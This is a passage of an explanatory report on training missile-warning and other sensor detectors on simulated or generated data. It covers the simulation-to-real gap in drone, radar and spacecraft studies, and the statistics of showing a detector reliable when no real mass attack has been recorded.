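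Scientists who look for methane leaks from space use similar methods because they have few labelled examples. *Plume Segmentation from MethaneSAT with Cross-Sensor Transfer Learning and Physics-Informed Postprocessing* (2026) describes inserting simulated gas plumes into real satellite measurements. In another project, researchers randomly paired simulated plumes with real satellite tiles and changed the pairs for each pass through the training data. They simulated the plumes in two dimensions, which saved time and lost little because the satellite measures the total methane along each line of sight.

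The second project, described in *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning on hyperspectral radiance* (2026), didn't have enough real plumes to fully check the simulated ones. The researchers argue that the synthetic plumes must be realistic enough because the trained detector gave useful results on real images. That argument is reasonable for methane, which leaks every day, but it can't be made for a large nuclear attack because there are no real images of one to test a detector on.

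### From one missile to an attack

To simulate an attack, a developer also needs a scenario that specifies how many missiles are launched, where and when, what decoys they release, and whether early explosions disable any sensors. The program then runs the sensor calculation for each missile.

Developers can use physics to calculate roughly how a given missile looks from orbit, but not how many missiles an enemy would fire first. For that, they may write the scenario by hand or use an agent-based model, in which simulated commanders, crews and weapons follow rules and react to one another. Deng writes that even simple agent-based models can produce behaviour that their developers did not expect. His example is training a rescue system to recognize people standing on roofs during a flood, a scene that real recordings seldom include.

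People choose the rules and the available actions in an agent-based model. The rules can combine in surprising ways, but if no simulated commander can launch from a new area, no run will include such a launch.

Synthetic data also can't cover every possible attack. If 20 launch areas can each fire or hold back, there are more than a million combinations, even without variations in timing or weather. A developer can draw thousands of these at random, but has to guess at an enemy's plans to decide how much of the training set each type of attack should get. NORAD's 1979 exercise software was also a scenario simulator, and it shows that a simulated attack can look convincing to trained crews without being a good forecast of a real one.

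### Random settings

Developers rarely know the right value for every setting, so they may vary the settings at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Each image might have a different plume temperature, cloud height, amount of blur and level of noise. If *θ* stands for the settings and *w* for the detector's parameters, training looks for the *w* that gives the lowest average error over many random values of *θ*:

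minimize over *w*: E[error(*w*, *θ*)].

Developers hope that real recordings will fall within the range of variations the detector was trained on. In the earlier example, where plumes were 19 per cent too bright, varying their brightness by 40 per cent either way would have included the correct value.

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used this technique to make 20,000 scenes containing 29,945 drones. In Blender, a 3D graphics program, they randomly changed each drone's position and angle, the camera, the light and how strongly the drone glowed. They then added noise or blur to some images. Blender recorded where every drone was, which gave them the labels.

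Even a randomly generated dataset can contain assumptions. In one such dataset, drones glow more strongly against darker backgrounds to maintain enough contrast. That is sensible for teaching a detector what a drone looks like, but a warning detector trained the same way might get too few examples of missiles that barely stand out.

Randomisation also can't vary an effect that the simulator leaves out, such as stray light inside the telescope. Choosing each setting at random, independently of the others, produces scenes that never occur, such as tropical cloud over Arctic ice, and seldom produces dangerous coincidences. If a false alarm requires three settings to each be in the top tenth of their range, that combination will appear in about one in 1,000 images. Very wide ranges may also cause more false alarms, because the detector may learn to accept almost any bright spot as a missile.

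### Generative models

Simulated images often lack the noise found in real ones. In *Self-Attending Task Generative Adversarial Network for Realistic Satellite Image Creation*, Toner and Fletcher (2021) simulated telescope images of satellites but found it impractical to precisely model stray light, light scattered by clouds and small movements of the telescope mount. They trained a neural network to learn the noise from real images instead.

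They used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator *G* turns random numbers *z* into images. The discriminator *D* receives both real images *x* and generated ones, and estimates the probability that each is real. Training adjusts both networks according to

min over *G*, max over *D*: E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))].

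*D* improves at telling real images from generated ones, while *G* improves at producing images that *D* mistakes for real.

An earlier type of GAN that Toner and Fletcher tried often added objects that weren't in the scene or erased ones that were. In a warning dataset, an added spot would look like a missile labelled as background, and an erased missile would leave empty sky labelled "missile". To prevent this, they had the generator produce only the noise, which they added to a clean simulated scene, and they included a third network that looked for the satellites. Training penalized the generator when this network missed satellites or found extra ones. Their images had realistic bright pixels and large noise patterns that the physics simulator had left out. A detector trained on these images did better on real images than one trained on plain simulations, but much worse than one trained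 on real data.

*Training robust anomaly detection using ML-Enhanced simulations* (Feldman, 2020) proposes a similar approach for spotting faults in satellites. One network would learn to turn a crude simulation into a realistic signal, and another would add noise. Both would learn from data recorded while satellites were working normally, and developers would then apply them to simulated faults. Feldman leaves open whether the result would be valid for a fault unlike anything in the real data. He demonstrated the method only on artificial waves because the pandemic had cut off access to the detailed simulators he planned to use.

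Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making images, according to Deng. During training, a program adds noise to real images step by step, and a network learns to remove it. To create a new image, the network starts with pure noise and removes it gradually, often guided by a written description.

Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024), in *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, applied a text-to-image model to nuclear power plants, another subject with few real examples. They collected 202 images of 185 plants and trained an existing model further on them. In a separate test, they used variations of a single image of the Neckarwestheim plant in Germany, then asked the model for images of the plant in different seasons and places. An image of Neckarwestheim in a desert shows the German plant in a new setting, but it contains no information about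 how engineers would design a plant for a desert.

Nguyen and colleagues also had trouble measuring the quality of their generated images. They had too few real images to compare the two sets reliably, so they used a score that doesn't require real images for comparison. Some generated sets scored higher than the real photographs. A developer with only a handful of missile recordings would have the same problem.

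In *Using Game Engines and Machine Learning to Create Synthetic Satellite Imagery* (2024), Hoster, Al-Sayed and colleagues built imaginary nuclear plants in a video-game engine, which let them control the time of day, the cloud and the number of cars in the car park. They then used a generative model to make the pictures look more realistic. The model sometimes removed small details, including cars and steam, which they had to paste back in. When they gave the word "winter" too much weight, the model produced backgrounds seen from near the ground, probably because it had been trained on few satellite images. Losing small details is a particular danger for missile warning, where the whole target may be a few pixels wide.

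They also say that their own ideas of what a nuclear plant looks like biased the images. They based the buildings on what they knew of existing plants and used a photograph of a real one as a guide. The generative model had also been trained on pictures of existing plants.

Liiv and colleagues made the backgrounds of their drone scenes with a generative model designed for ordinary photographs, and some of the images showed heat in the wrong places. They discarded 389 of the 1,751 backgrounds for faults like this, and warn that even the ones they kept are not physically accurate.

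### Comparing the four kinds of data

| | Real | Hybrid | Simulated | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | High; needs sensors and expert labelling | Low once backgrounds exist | High to build a good simulator, then low per image | Low to moderate, mostly computing |
| **Quantity** | Limited by events | Large, but backgrounds repeat | Almost unlimited | Almost unlimited |
| **Label certainty** | Varies; a few labels remain disputed | Certain for the inserted target, less so for the background | Certain about what the program put in | Uncertain if the model adds or removes objects |
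| **Coverage of unseen events** | None | New targets in recorded scenes | Anything the authors can describe | Mostly variations on earlier images |
| **Realism** | Full, for that sensor and day | Real clutter, simulated target | Depends on the physics and settings | Can look real but break physical laws |
| **Secrecy** | Usually secret | Secret if its backgrounds or sensor settings are | Can be public, though accurate settings may be secret | May reveal secret training images |

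Deng suggests that synthetic data could let allies share examples without revealing sensitive recordings. That works for a simulator built from public physics, but a simulator that accurately reproduces a secret satellite's sensitivity would reveal that sensitivity. Diffusion models can reproduce some of their training images, and Deng cites research that found them less private than GANs.

He also thinks that synthetic data are harder for an enemy to tamper with than recordings from distant or uncontrolled places. However, someone who secretly changed one setting in a simulator could affect every image it made afterwards.

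### Imagination and evidence

For this task, a simulator's main advantage over a generative model is that it can produce an attack nobody has recorded. Its physics comes from laboratory measurements, engine tests and real flights, so it adds evidence from outside the missile archive. Suppose all ten recorded missiles of one type burned for between 200 and 240 seconds. An engineer could still simulate one that burned for 130 seconds and use the laws of motion to calculate a plausible path. But someone has to think of including the shorter burn. The designers at Thule, for example, left out the Moon, although the physics of its echo was well understood.

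A generative model trained on those ten recordings could make 10,000 images with different clouds and noise. Most would probably show missiles that burned for about as long as the originals. Information theory gives a limit here. Let *W* stand for the way attacks would really look, *D* for the recordings and *G* for images generated from *D* alone. Then

*I*(*W*; *G*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*),

where *I* is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. The generated images can't contain more information about attacks than the recordings did.

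However, most modern generative models are also trained on millions of other pictures, so they do add outside information. A model trained on many pictures of clouds may usefully combine clouds with a missile from a different recording. But none of those pictures shows a real large nuclear attack. Some may come from films, and a model could reproduce a film-maker's idea of one.

Developers can widen a simulator's coverage by asking separate teams to design attacks independently. The teams' designs would probably differ in useful ways, but if the teams had all read the same intelligence reports, they might overlook the same kinds of attack.

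Too many synthetic examples can make a system worse, even if each one is good. Deng warns that the system can fit the synthetic data so closely that it does worse on other data, and says that the best number depends on the mix of real and synthetic data. If a developer adds 100,000 simulated missiles to 100 real ones, only about 0.1 per cent of the positive examples are real. Giving each real example more weight in training can offset this.

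### Training on recycled data

A further problem can arise when a generative model learns from the output of an earlier one. Suppose a simple model learns the average and the spread of missile brightness from *M* examples, then generates *M* new ones, and the next model learns only from those. Small samples tend to miss the extremes. If each model estimates the variance, a measure of spread, by adding up the squared distances of its examples from their average and dividing by *M*, the expected variance after *n* rounds is

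(1 − 1/*M*)ⁿ

times the original. With 50 examples, it falls to about 36 per cent of its starting value after 50 rounds.

Rare types can disappear much faster. If 1 per cent of missiles belong to an unusual type, a random sample of 200 has about a 13 per cent chance of containing none of them. A model trained only on a sample without that type has no examples of it to reproduce, and later models in the chain won't recover it.

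This happens when generated data replace the original data and nobody adds new recordings or removes bad examples. Keeping the real recordings in every round of training greatly reduces the problem. An ordinary physics simulator doesn't have this problem, because running its equations repeatedly doesn't change them. But unlabeled generated images in an archive of real recordings could cause it without anyone noticing.

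## How well do detectors trained on synthetic data work on real data?

A detector trained only on synthetic data usually does worse on real data than one trained on real data, even if it had far more training examples. Engineers call this loss the simulation-to-real gap. In public experiments, it has ranged from about ten percentage points to almost complete failure. The gap tends to be smaller when the simulator's developers knew exactly which objects would be in the test, and adding a few real examples to the training data usually narrows it. The best public evidence concerns targets other than missiles, mainly drones, military vehicles and spacecraft.

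### Drones in thermal images

In August 2026, Liiv and colleagues reported a test of their 20,000 synthetic drone scenes as training data. They trained nine detectors from three families on the scenes and tested them on 3,000 real thermal images from public collections. For comparison, they also trained the same detectors on only 100 real images, and on the synthetic scenes followed by those 100 images. All the detectors had already had some training on ordinary photographs.

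The score in the table is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1. It is higher when a detector finds more of the drones, makes fewer false reports and draws boxes more accurately around the drones.

| Detector | Synthetic only | 100 real images only | Synthetic, then 100 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR, large | 0.463 | 0.698 | 0.713 |
| YOLOv13, large | 0.382 | 0.593 | 0.656 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.287 | 0.012 | 0.364 |

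Eight of the nine detectors performed better when trained on 100 real images than on 20,000 synthetic ones. The exception was Faster R-CNN, an older design that learned almost nothing from the 100 real images alone.

Some of the gap comes from how precisely the detectors placed their boxes. The score is an average over ten levels of strictness, which require from 50 to 95 per cent overlap between the detector's box and the correct one. If a drone fills a box of 20 by 20 pixels and the detector's box is four pixels too far to one side, the boxes share 320 of their combined 480 pixels, or 67 per cent, which passes only four of the ten levels. At the 50 per cent level alone, the large RF-DETR scored 0.880 after synthetic training and 0.972 after real training, so the gap shrinks from 0.235 to 0.092. The 50 per cent score is the better guide for missile warning, where the first task is to notice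 the spot.

Liiv and colleagues also measured how the synthetic images differed from the real ones. Real drones heat up unevenly, and a measure of sharp brightness changes was more than four times as high within them as within the synthetic drones. A real thermal camera also continually adjusts its contrast to suit the scene, which the simulation didn't reproduce. The synthetic backgrounds were, if anything, too varied. By one measure, they contained the equivalent of about 135 distinct kinds of scene, compared with 40 in the test images.

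The 3,000 test images contain 3,000 drones and no birds, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the detectors would raise false alarms over an empty sky. The researchers also trained each version only once, so the small difference between 0.698 and 0.713 could be due to chance.

### Military vehicles in radar images

Radar researchers have worked on the same problem for longer. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the path of an aircraft or satellite into a picture of the ground. Most studies of automatic recognition use MSTAR, a collection of real radar images of tanks and other vehicles that is more than 20 years old. In the usual test, a program sorts 3,203 of these images into ten vehicle types.

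The SAMPLE dataset pairs some of the real images with simulated ones. Its makers used photographs from the original measurements to position the doors and hatches on each computer model, according to their overview, *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*. Details of a few centimetres matter because the radar's wavelength is about three centimetres. Even so, a network that was nearly perfect when trained on real images did far worse when trained on the simulated ones.

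Early attempts to close the gap altered the images. Scarnati and Lewis (2019, *A deep learning approach to the Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled ...*) reduced the grainy noise typical of radar and transferred background clutter between images, which helped when there were no real images to train on. Other researchers then combined training techniques such as adding random noise and randomly switching off parts of the network. The best combination averaged 91 per cent on SAMPLE's real images without real training data.

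That result did not hold when the simulated vehicles matched the real ones less closely. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) trained the same kind of network with the same techniques on new images, simulated from vehicle models found on the internet. The simulated bulldozer, for example, had its blade raised, while the real one's blade rested on the ground. Accuracy fell from 91 to 20 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing among the ten vehicle types. Randomly shifting the vehicles' positions during training raised accuracy only to 31 per cent.

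The network learned its synthetic examples normally each time, and a developer with no real images to test it on would have seen nothing wrong in the training results.

SAMPLE made the task easier in several ways. Its simulated vehicles were nearly identical to the real ones, and it covered only 70 of the 360 degrees of viewing directions. Its makers also shifted each real image to line up with its simulated partner, which nobody could do in the field without already knowing what the vehicle was. Researchers still use SAMPLE as a hard test, as in *Knowledge-Informed Neural Network for Complex-Valued SAR Image Recognition* (2025). It is hard for a network with no special training, but much easier than recognizing an unfamiliar tank.

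Later results on the full MSTAR test are much better:

| Training data, all synthetic | Accuracy on real images |
|---|---|
| MOCEM simulator, methods that had done best on SAMPLE (2022) | 20% |
| MOCEM, random settings and adversarial training (2022) | 75% |
| MOCEM, improved method (2025) | 81% |
| Salsa simulator (2025) | 86% |
| MOCEM and Salsa together (2025) | 88% |
| Salsa with nine kinds of ground (2026) | 87% |

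Adversarial training makes small changes to each image, chosen to increase the network's error as much as possible, then trains the network on the changed images. In the 2022 study, it worked best when combined with random changes to properties such as background clutter and sensor noise.

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) then compared two simulators in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, using the same vehicle models and training method for both. MOCEM searches for the shapes that produce the strongest echoes, while Salsa traces many rays as they bounce off the vehicle. Both use similar physics, but this difference alone changed accuracy by almost six percentage points. Using both simulators gave the best result, probably because their errors partly offset each other.

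In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much it matters to simulate radar pulses that bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning. Accuracy on the real images was 78 per cent when the simulator left out these bounces, 79 per cent when it included them with flat ground, and 86 per cent with the best of nine rough surfaces. Each training set had 21,600 images, so the differences came from the physics and not from the amount of data.

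Among the rough surfaces, the choice of ground still changed accuracy by about four percentage points, and the researchers needed real test images to tell which surface worked best. Training on all nine surfaces at once avoided the need to choose and gave 87 per cent accuracy.

A network trained on real MSTAR images scores close to 100 per cent, an apparent gap of about 12 points. A fair comparison would probably show a smaller gap, because the real training and test images show the same vehicles in the same places, so a network can do well partly by recognizing the background. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) similarly argues that success under MSTAR's ideal conditions doesn't show that the recognition problem is solved.

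In the 2025 study, the network mistook 20 per cent of the T-72 tanks for the similar T-62. Counting the two as one type raises overall accuracy from 88 to 92 per cent. A missile detector might likewise confuse two missiles with similar engines, which would have little effect on detecting a launch but could affect the estimate of the missile's range.

Most of the researchers work for Scalian, the company that develops both simulators, and the French defence ministry funded the work. The researchers report similar results on a second set of real images, which showed different vehicles, came from a different radar, and were new to the training team. They give no figures for this second test, though it would be stronger evidence than the first.

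### Spacecraft, satellite images and seismic records

A performance gap can appear even before a detector is tested on real data. For *Synthetic Data for Semantic Image Segmentation of Imagery of Unmanned Spacecraft*, Armstrong, Drakontaidis and Lui (2022) made 60,000 synthetic visible-light images of four spacecraft and trained networks to mark parts such as solar panels and antennas. They scored the overlap between the marked pixels and the correct ones from 0 to 1.

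The best network scored 0.87 on new synthetic pictures of the same four spacecraft. No network scored above about 0.25 on synthetic pictures of a fifth spacecraft. Scores on three real photographs of other spacecraft were between 0.21 and 0.28.

The scores were about as low on the fifth synthetic spacecraft as on the real photographs, so the main problem was probably a lack of variety rather than realism. Results for individual parts support this. The four training spacecraft had differently shaped solar panels, and the network still did fairly well on the fifth craft's panels, at 0.77. Only one of the four had a dish antenna, and the network's score for dishes fell from 0.95 to almost zero. A missile detector trained on simulations of only one kind of decoy might fail on other kinds in the same way, however realistic the images.

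Real images from space are so scarce that researchers often test on laboratory photographs of model spacecraft. *A Survey on Deep Learning-Based Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (Pauly, Rharbaoui and colleagues, 2023) reviews methods for judging a spacecraft's position and orientation from a single image. It reports that accuracy drops significantly between synthetic and laboratory images, and that laboratory images also differ from those taken in space. Laboratory tests therefore do not measure any further drop in accuracy between the laboratory and space.

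Two studies described earlier are closer to missile warning because they involve small targets. In Toner and Fletcher's telescope study, training on real images still worked much better than training on the best synthetic ones. The methane detectors found real leaks after training on simulated plumes, but their developers had real background images from the same satellite they would use.

Nuclear monitoring has few positive examples. *Global Nuclear Explosion Discrimination Using a Convolutional Neural Network* (Barama and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on real seismic records to distinguish underground nuclear explosions from earthquakes and noise. The researchers left the North Korean tests out of training, which made them a useful check on a test site the network had not seen, and they called the results promising. Because the training data were real, the study doesn't show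 how well a detector trained on synthetic data would work on real data.

Borders and colleagues' report on the 2021 workshop explains why having so few events is a problem. Researchers often have only a handful of real events but thousands of measurements of each. Suppose a developer has records of six explosions and six earthquakes, with 10,000 yes-or-no measurements that are pure chance. Each measurement has a 1 in 2,048 chance of separating the two groups perfectly, so about five should do so. A program could pick one of those five, score 100 per cent on the 12 events and do no better than chance on new ones.

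The workshop's speakers recommended using physics to discard irrelevant measurements and create new examples. According to the report, models that rely on data without knowledge of physics will fail spectacularly in real use.

### How much real data is enough?

Synthetic data helps more when a detector does poorly without it. In the drone study, training on synthetic data before the 100 real images raised Faster R-CNN's score by 0.352. The other eight detectors already did fairly well with the real images alone, and their scores rose by 0.015 to 0.063.

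Good synthetic data can be useful even when real data are plentiful. In an experiment on MSTAR vehicles, Raeker, Hill and colleagues (2023) found that synthetic images could reduce the amount of real data needed by more than half without lowering accuracy. Their synthetic images were high-quality and corresponded to the MSTAR images, so a developer with only a rough idea of an enemy missile should expect a smaller reduction.

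Replacing real data with synthetic data is riskier than adding synthetic data to a real set. *ARNI Site Visit Poster* reproduces a result from SAMPLE's makers in which performance fell once synthetic images made up more than 60 per cent of the training data. The poster promotes a rival method and gives few details, but it describes the synthetic images as replacements for real ones. The drop may therefore come from losing real images. If so, the 60 per cent figure would not be a general limit on synthetic data.

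In a research problem posed with SAMPLE, a network has real images of some vehicle types but only synthetic images of the rest. Missile warning is similar, because a detector would have only synthetic examples of a mass attack. In both cases, the average score over all types could be excellent even if the system failed on the types it knew only from simulation.

### A limit on the error

Shai Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, showed what determines how badly a detector can do when it moves from one kind of data to another. For a detector *h* trained on synthetic data,

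error_real(*h*) ≤ error_synthetic(*h*) + ½*d* + *λ*.

The left side is the share of real examples the detector gets wrong, and the first term on the right is the same share for synthetic examples. A developer can make that term very small by training longer or using a larger network.

The second term measures how different the synthetic and real data are, from the point of view of the detectors that the training method could produce. Take any two of these detectors and count how often they disagree on synthetic examples and on real ones. The largest difference between those two rates, over all possible pairs, is ½*d*. Developers can estimate it roughly without labels by training a program to tell synthetic recordings from real ones. If the program is wrong half the time, it is only guessing and ½*d* is near zero. If it is wrong a fraction *e* of the time, a common estimate is

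½*d* ≈ 1 − 2*e*.

Suppose a detector makes errors on 1 per cent of synthetic examples, a program that separates synthetic examples from real ones is wrong 40 per cent of the time, and *λ* is 3 per cent. Then the error on real data is at most about 1 + 20 + 3 = 24 per cent, and may be much lower. If the program can always tell the two kinds apart, the upper limit exceeds 100 per cent and so is uninformative.

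Liiv and colleagues' results show that measuring how much synthetic data differs from real data isn't enough to predict how well a detector will work. When they added ordinary colour photographs of birds to the synthetic training data, the combined set became less similar to the real thermal images. All nine detectors still scored higher on the real images than after training on synthetic data alone. The researchers suggest that the detectors learned to recognize drone-like shapes from the bird photographs.

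The last term, *λ*, is the smallest total error that any single detector could make on the two kinds of data. In other words, if *h*\* is one of the detectors that the training method could produce,

*λ* = min over *h*\* of [error_synthetic(*h*\*) + error_real(*h*\*)].

A single detector can't do well on both synthetic and real data when the same signal means different things in the simulator and in the world.

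A simulator might make every missile flicker and every sunlit cloud steady when the reverse is true. If half the spots are missiles in both the synthetic and the real recordings, the two sets contain the same mix of flickering and steady spots, so *d* is zero. Yet a detector can be perfect on the synthetic data and wrong about every real spot, and *λ* is 1. If the simulator had the flicker right, *λ* would be zero, but the unlabelled recordings would look the same, so a developer can tell the two cases apart only with labels.

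Real recordings of background can show how often a detector raises false alarms, but not how often it would miss a mass attack. The miss rate is part of error_real and therefore of *λ*. Averaging the error over all recordings would hide this problem. If one recording in a million showed an attack, a detector that never reported anything would have an error of only 0.0001 per cent. Giving attacks and background equal weight would require labelled recordings of real mass attacks, and there are none.

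### Fine-tuning on a few real examples

Fine-tuning takes a detector trained on synthetic data and trains it further on a small number of real examples. The detector keeps much of what it learned about shapes and movement but adjusts to the real sensor's noise and contrast. In the drone study, fine-tuning on 100 real images raised the large RF-DETR's score from 0.463 to 0.713.

Fine-tuning on real images can also make a detector worse. Faster R-CNN scored 0.331 after training on synthetic images of drones and colour photographs of birds. Liiv and colleagues then fine-tuned it on 100 real thermal images of drones and 100 of birds, and its score fell to 0.290. It found more of the drones but made many more false detections.

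A missile-warning developer could fine-tune a detector on real recordings of space launches or regional missiles, which would help it handle a new satellite's noise and blur. But too much fine-tuning on single launches could weaken what the detector had learned from simulated salvos, because its parameters would shift to fit the real examples. The developer could reduce this risk by including some simulated salvos in the fine-tuning data, but would still be relying on the simulator to represent salvos accurately.

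### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation trains a detector on both synthetic and real examples, and the real ones don't always need labels. *IRASNet* (2024) distinguishes it from domain generalization, which trains only on synthetic data and tries to make the detector work on any real data. The MSTAR experiments with Salsa are an example of domain generalization.

One common version adds a second network, trained to classify examples as synthetic or real from the features the detector extracts. To make *d* smaller, the detector learns features that help it find targets but don't help the second network tell synthetic examples from real ones. Another version alters the synthetic images to look more like real ones. Camus and colleagues reported in 2022 that two groups had used generative adversarial networks to do this to radar images of vehicles, and had reached almost 95 per cent accuracy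 on real images.

One of those groups, led by Camus, also found that the network could not improve images of vehicle types missing from its own training data. The differences it had learned between simulated and real images of some vehicles did not carry over to others. A network trained to make simulated space launches look real could fail in the same way on a simulated mass attack.

Matching the features of synthetic and real data can also make a detector less accurate if the two sets contain different shares of missiles. Suppose half the synthetic examples are missiles but only one real recording in 1,000 is. If training makes the features match perfectly, a detector that reports half the synthetic examples as missiles will also report half the real recordings. At least 49.9 per cent of the real recordings would then be false alarms, even if the detector was perfect on the synthetic data.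 To correct for this, developers need the true share of missiles, and nobody knows what that would be in an attack.

Some newer methods use the detector's own predictions as temporary labels for real examples. *Boosting SAR ATR with simulated data* (2026) describes a radar system that assigns these labels when three different ways of analysing an image agree. This filters out some errors, but if all three make the same mistake, the system trains on a wrong label.

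### Anomaly detection

A developer can also avoid the need for attack examples by training only on background. The program learns which recordings are normal and reports anything sufficiently unusual. If *p*(*x*) is the probability density that it gives to a recording *x*, it might report the recording when

−log *p*(*x*) > *t*,

where *t* is a threshold set from ordinary background. A lower threshold catches more strange events and more harmless ones.

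The Vela satellites' gamma-ray detectors used a simple form of this idea, which is how they recorded bursts from deep space. A detector trained only on examples of known explosions might have missed them. But scientists still needed years to work out what the bursts were.

Models that learn what normal data look like can mistake unfamiliar data for normal. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) trained models on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models then gave higher probabilities to photographs of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to the kind they were trained on. The house numbers were smoother and less varied, which made them easier to predict. A warning program with the same weakness might treat blank output from a blinded sensor as normal. Researchers have since developed corrections, such as comparing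 the probabilities from two models, but these need testing on the unusual events that matter for early warning.

An anomaly detector could also report many of the fires and explosions that warning satellites pick up. Missile launches have become routine, so a detector trained on data from an ordinary year would learn to treat them as background unless the developer removed them from the data first.

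An attack by hundreds of missiles would still stand out because of the number of hot, climbing spots. Anomaly detection could therefore alert operators when the sensors record something outside the training data, but it could not distinguish an attack from an exercise or a fault.

### From drones and tanks to a mass attack

These experiments support using synthetic data for finding individual missiles. A rocket's exhaust is a physical signal, like a drone's heat, and developers can use real launches to adjust a detector and measure its errors. Deciding whether a bright spot is a rocket may also be easier than telling apart ten types of vehicle in radar images.

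A warning system needs much higher accuracy than the 87 or 88 per cent that counts as a good result in these studies. For the hypothetical sensor at the start, which recorded 100,000 harmless spots a day, a false-alarm rate of even 1 per cent would mean 1,000 false alarms a day. None of the experiments used enough ordinary background to measure the very low false-alarm rates that a warning system needs.

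Progress in these fields also depended on real tests. Researchers tested their method on 3,203 real images and learned that it could score 20 per cent rather than 91 per cent. They changed the training and the physics, tested again, and raised the score to 87 per cent over about four years. With only simulated tests, they could have kept the original method and believed that it worked.

Developers of warning detectors can repeat that process for space launches and regional missiles. For a mass attack, they could get some idea of the gap by removing every recording of Iran's large salvos from the training data, simulating such salvos using only what was known beforehand, and testing the detector on the real recordings. A large drop in performance would be a strong reason not to trust simulations of bigger attacks. A small drop would be encouraging, but the test would still include no intercontinental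 missiles, nuclear explosions or sensors damaged during the attack.

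## Can a detector be shown to be reliable when no real attack has been recorded?

Engineers can use real recordings to show that a detector reliably reports single launches of familiar missiles. They can't show that it would reliably report a large nuclear attack, because the statistics require real examples and there are none. Simulated attacks can supply examples, but the result then depends on the simulator's accuracy, which nobody can fully check without a real attack.

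### How many real launches does a test need?

Suppose a detector has a true detection rate of *p*, and testers run it on *n* independent recordings of real launches. The chance that it reports every one is *p*ⁿ. If it does, the testers can rule out any value of *p* that would have made a perfect score very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5 per cent. The lowest value they can't rule out is

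*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*).

Statisticians call this the 95 per cent lower confidence bound.

| Real events, all detected | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 6 | 61% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A seismic detector that recognized all six North Korean nuclear tests could still have a true miss rate of almost four in ten. If a detector recognizes each event with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of recognizing all *n* events is *p*ⁿ. With no events, this is *p*⁰, which equals 1 for every value of *p*. Even a detector that never reports anything would have missed no attacks, so the lack of misses is not evidence that a detector is reliable.

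To show a detection rate of at least 99 per cent, testers need 299 events if the detector misses none, or 473 if it misses one.

The Pentagon has the same difficulty with interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles. Its operational test office, DOT&E, reviews them every year. The review for fiscal year 2024, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, rates two versions of the Navy's SM-3 interceptor as reliable, but without statistical confidence because there have been relatively few live firings.

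Warning satellites have far more examples to work with. A detector that reported all of the roughly 2,400 missiles in Iran's recent attacks would have a lower bound of 99.9 per cent if every missile were an independent test. But missiles in the same salvo are often of similar types and fly through the same weather, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss others. If each salvo has *m* missiles and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a salvo, *n* missiles are worth roughly

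*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent ones. For 15 equal salvos of 160 missiles and an assumed correlation of 0.1, that comes to 142, and the bound falls to 98 per cent. If the detector always caught or missed a whole salvo together, there would be only 15 tests and the bound would be 82 per cent. The real salvos were very unequal in size, which lowers the effective number further. And a bound from Iranian missiles applies to intercontinental ones only if the detector handles both equally well.

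A Bayesian statistician can estimate a detector's detection rate without any recorded attacks by starting from an assumption about the rate and updating it as data arrive. If every rate from 0 to 100 per cent is assumed to be equally likely, the average is 50 per cent. With no attacks to learn from, the estimate stays at 50 per cent and reflects only the starting assumption.

A large attack might be easier to detect than a single launch, because the detector doesn't have to find every missile. If each of 300 missiles had an independent 90 per cent chance of detection, the detector would almost certainly report more than 240 of them, which is more than enough to raise an alarm. That is a good reason for some optimism, but the detections might not be independent. If all 300 missiles were a new type with unfamiliar exhaust, or if an early nuclear explosion blinded the satellite, the detector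 could miss most of them.

### Three hundred years without a false alarm

Testers can put a limit on the false-alarm rate in a similar way, using years of operation in place of launches. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of none in *T* years is

e^(−*rT*).

Suppose the requirement is fewer than one false alarm a century, or 0.01 a year. A clean record rules out a higher rate with 95 per cent confidence only if the chance above is no more than 5 per cent when *r* is 0.01. That takes about 300 years without a false alarm. If one false alarm occurred during the test, the test would have to last about 474 years.

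No detector will run unchanged through a 300-year test. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes a planned American constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, whose missions include missile warning. Each satellite will need replacing about every five years, so the test would span about 60 generations of satellites.

Pooling the records of many satellites doesn't shorten the test. A constellation of 300 collects 300 satellite-years of data a year, but a false alarm from any one satellite is a false alarm for the whole system. For the system to average less than one false alarm a century, each satellite has to average less than one in 30,000 years. Showing that takes 90,000 satellite-years, or 300 years for 300 satellites.

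Five years without a false alarm would show only that the false-alarm rate was below about 60 a century, and only for years like those five. If those years were peaceful, the record would contain little evidence of how the detector behaves during a war, when there are more launches, fires and explosions that it could misclassify as an attack.

### How likely is an alarm to be true?

Bayes' rule also gives the chance that an alarm about an attack is real:

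P(attack | alarm) = *ad* / [*ad* + (1 − *a*)*f*],

where *a* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack on any day (*a*) is one in a million, the chance that the detector reports an attack (*d*) is 99 per cent, and the chance of a false alarm on any day (*f*) is one in 10,000, or about one every 27 years. In 100 million days there would be 100 attacks, and the detector would report 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 per cent of its alarms would be real.

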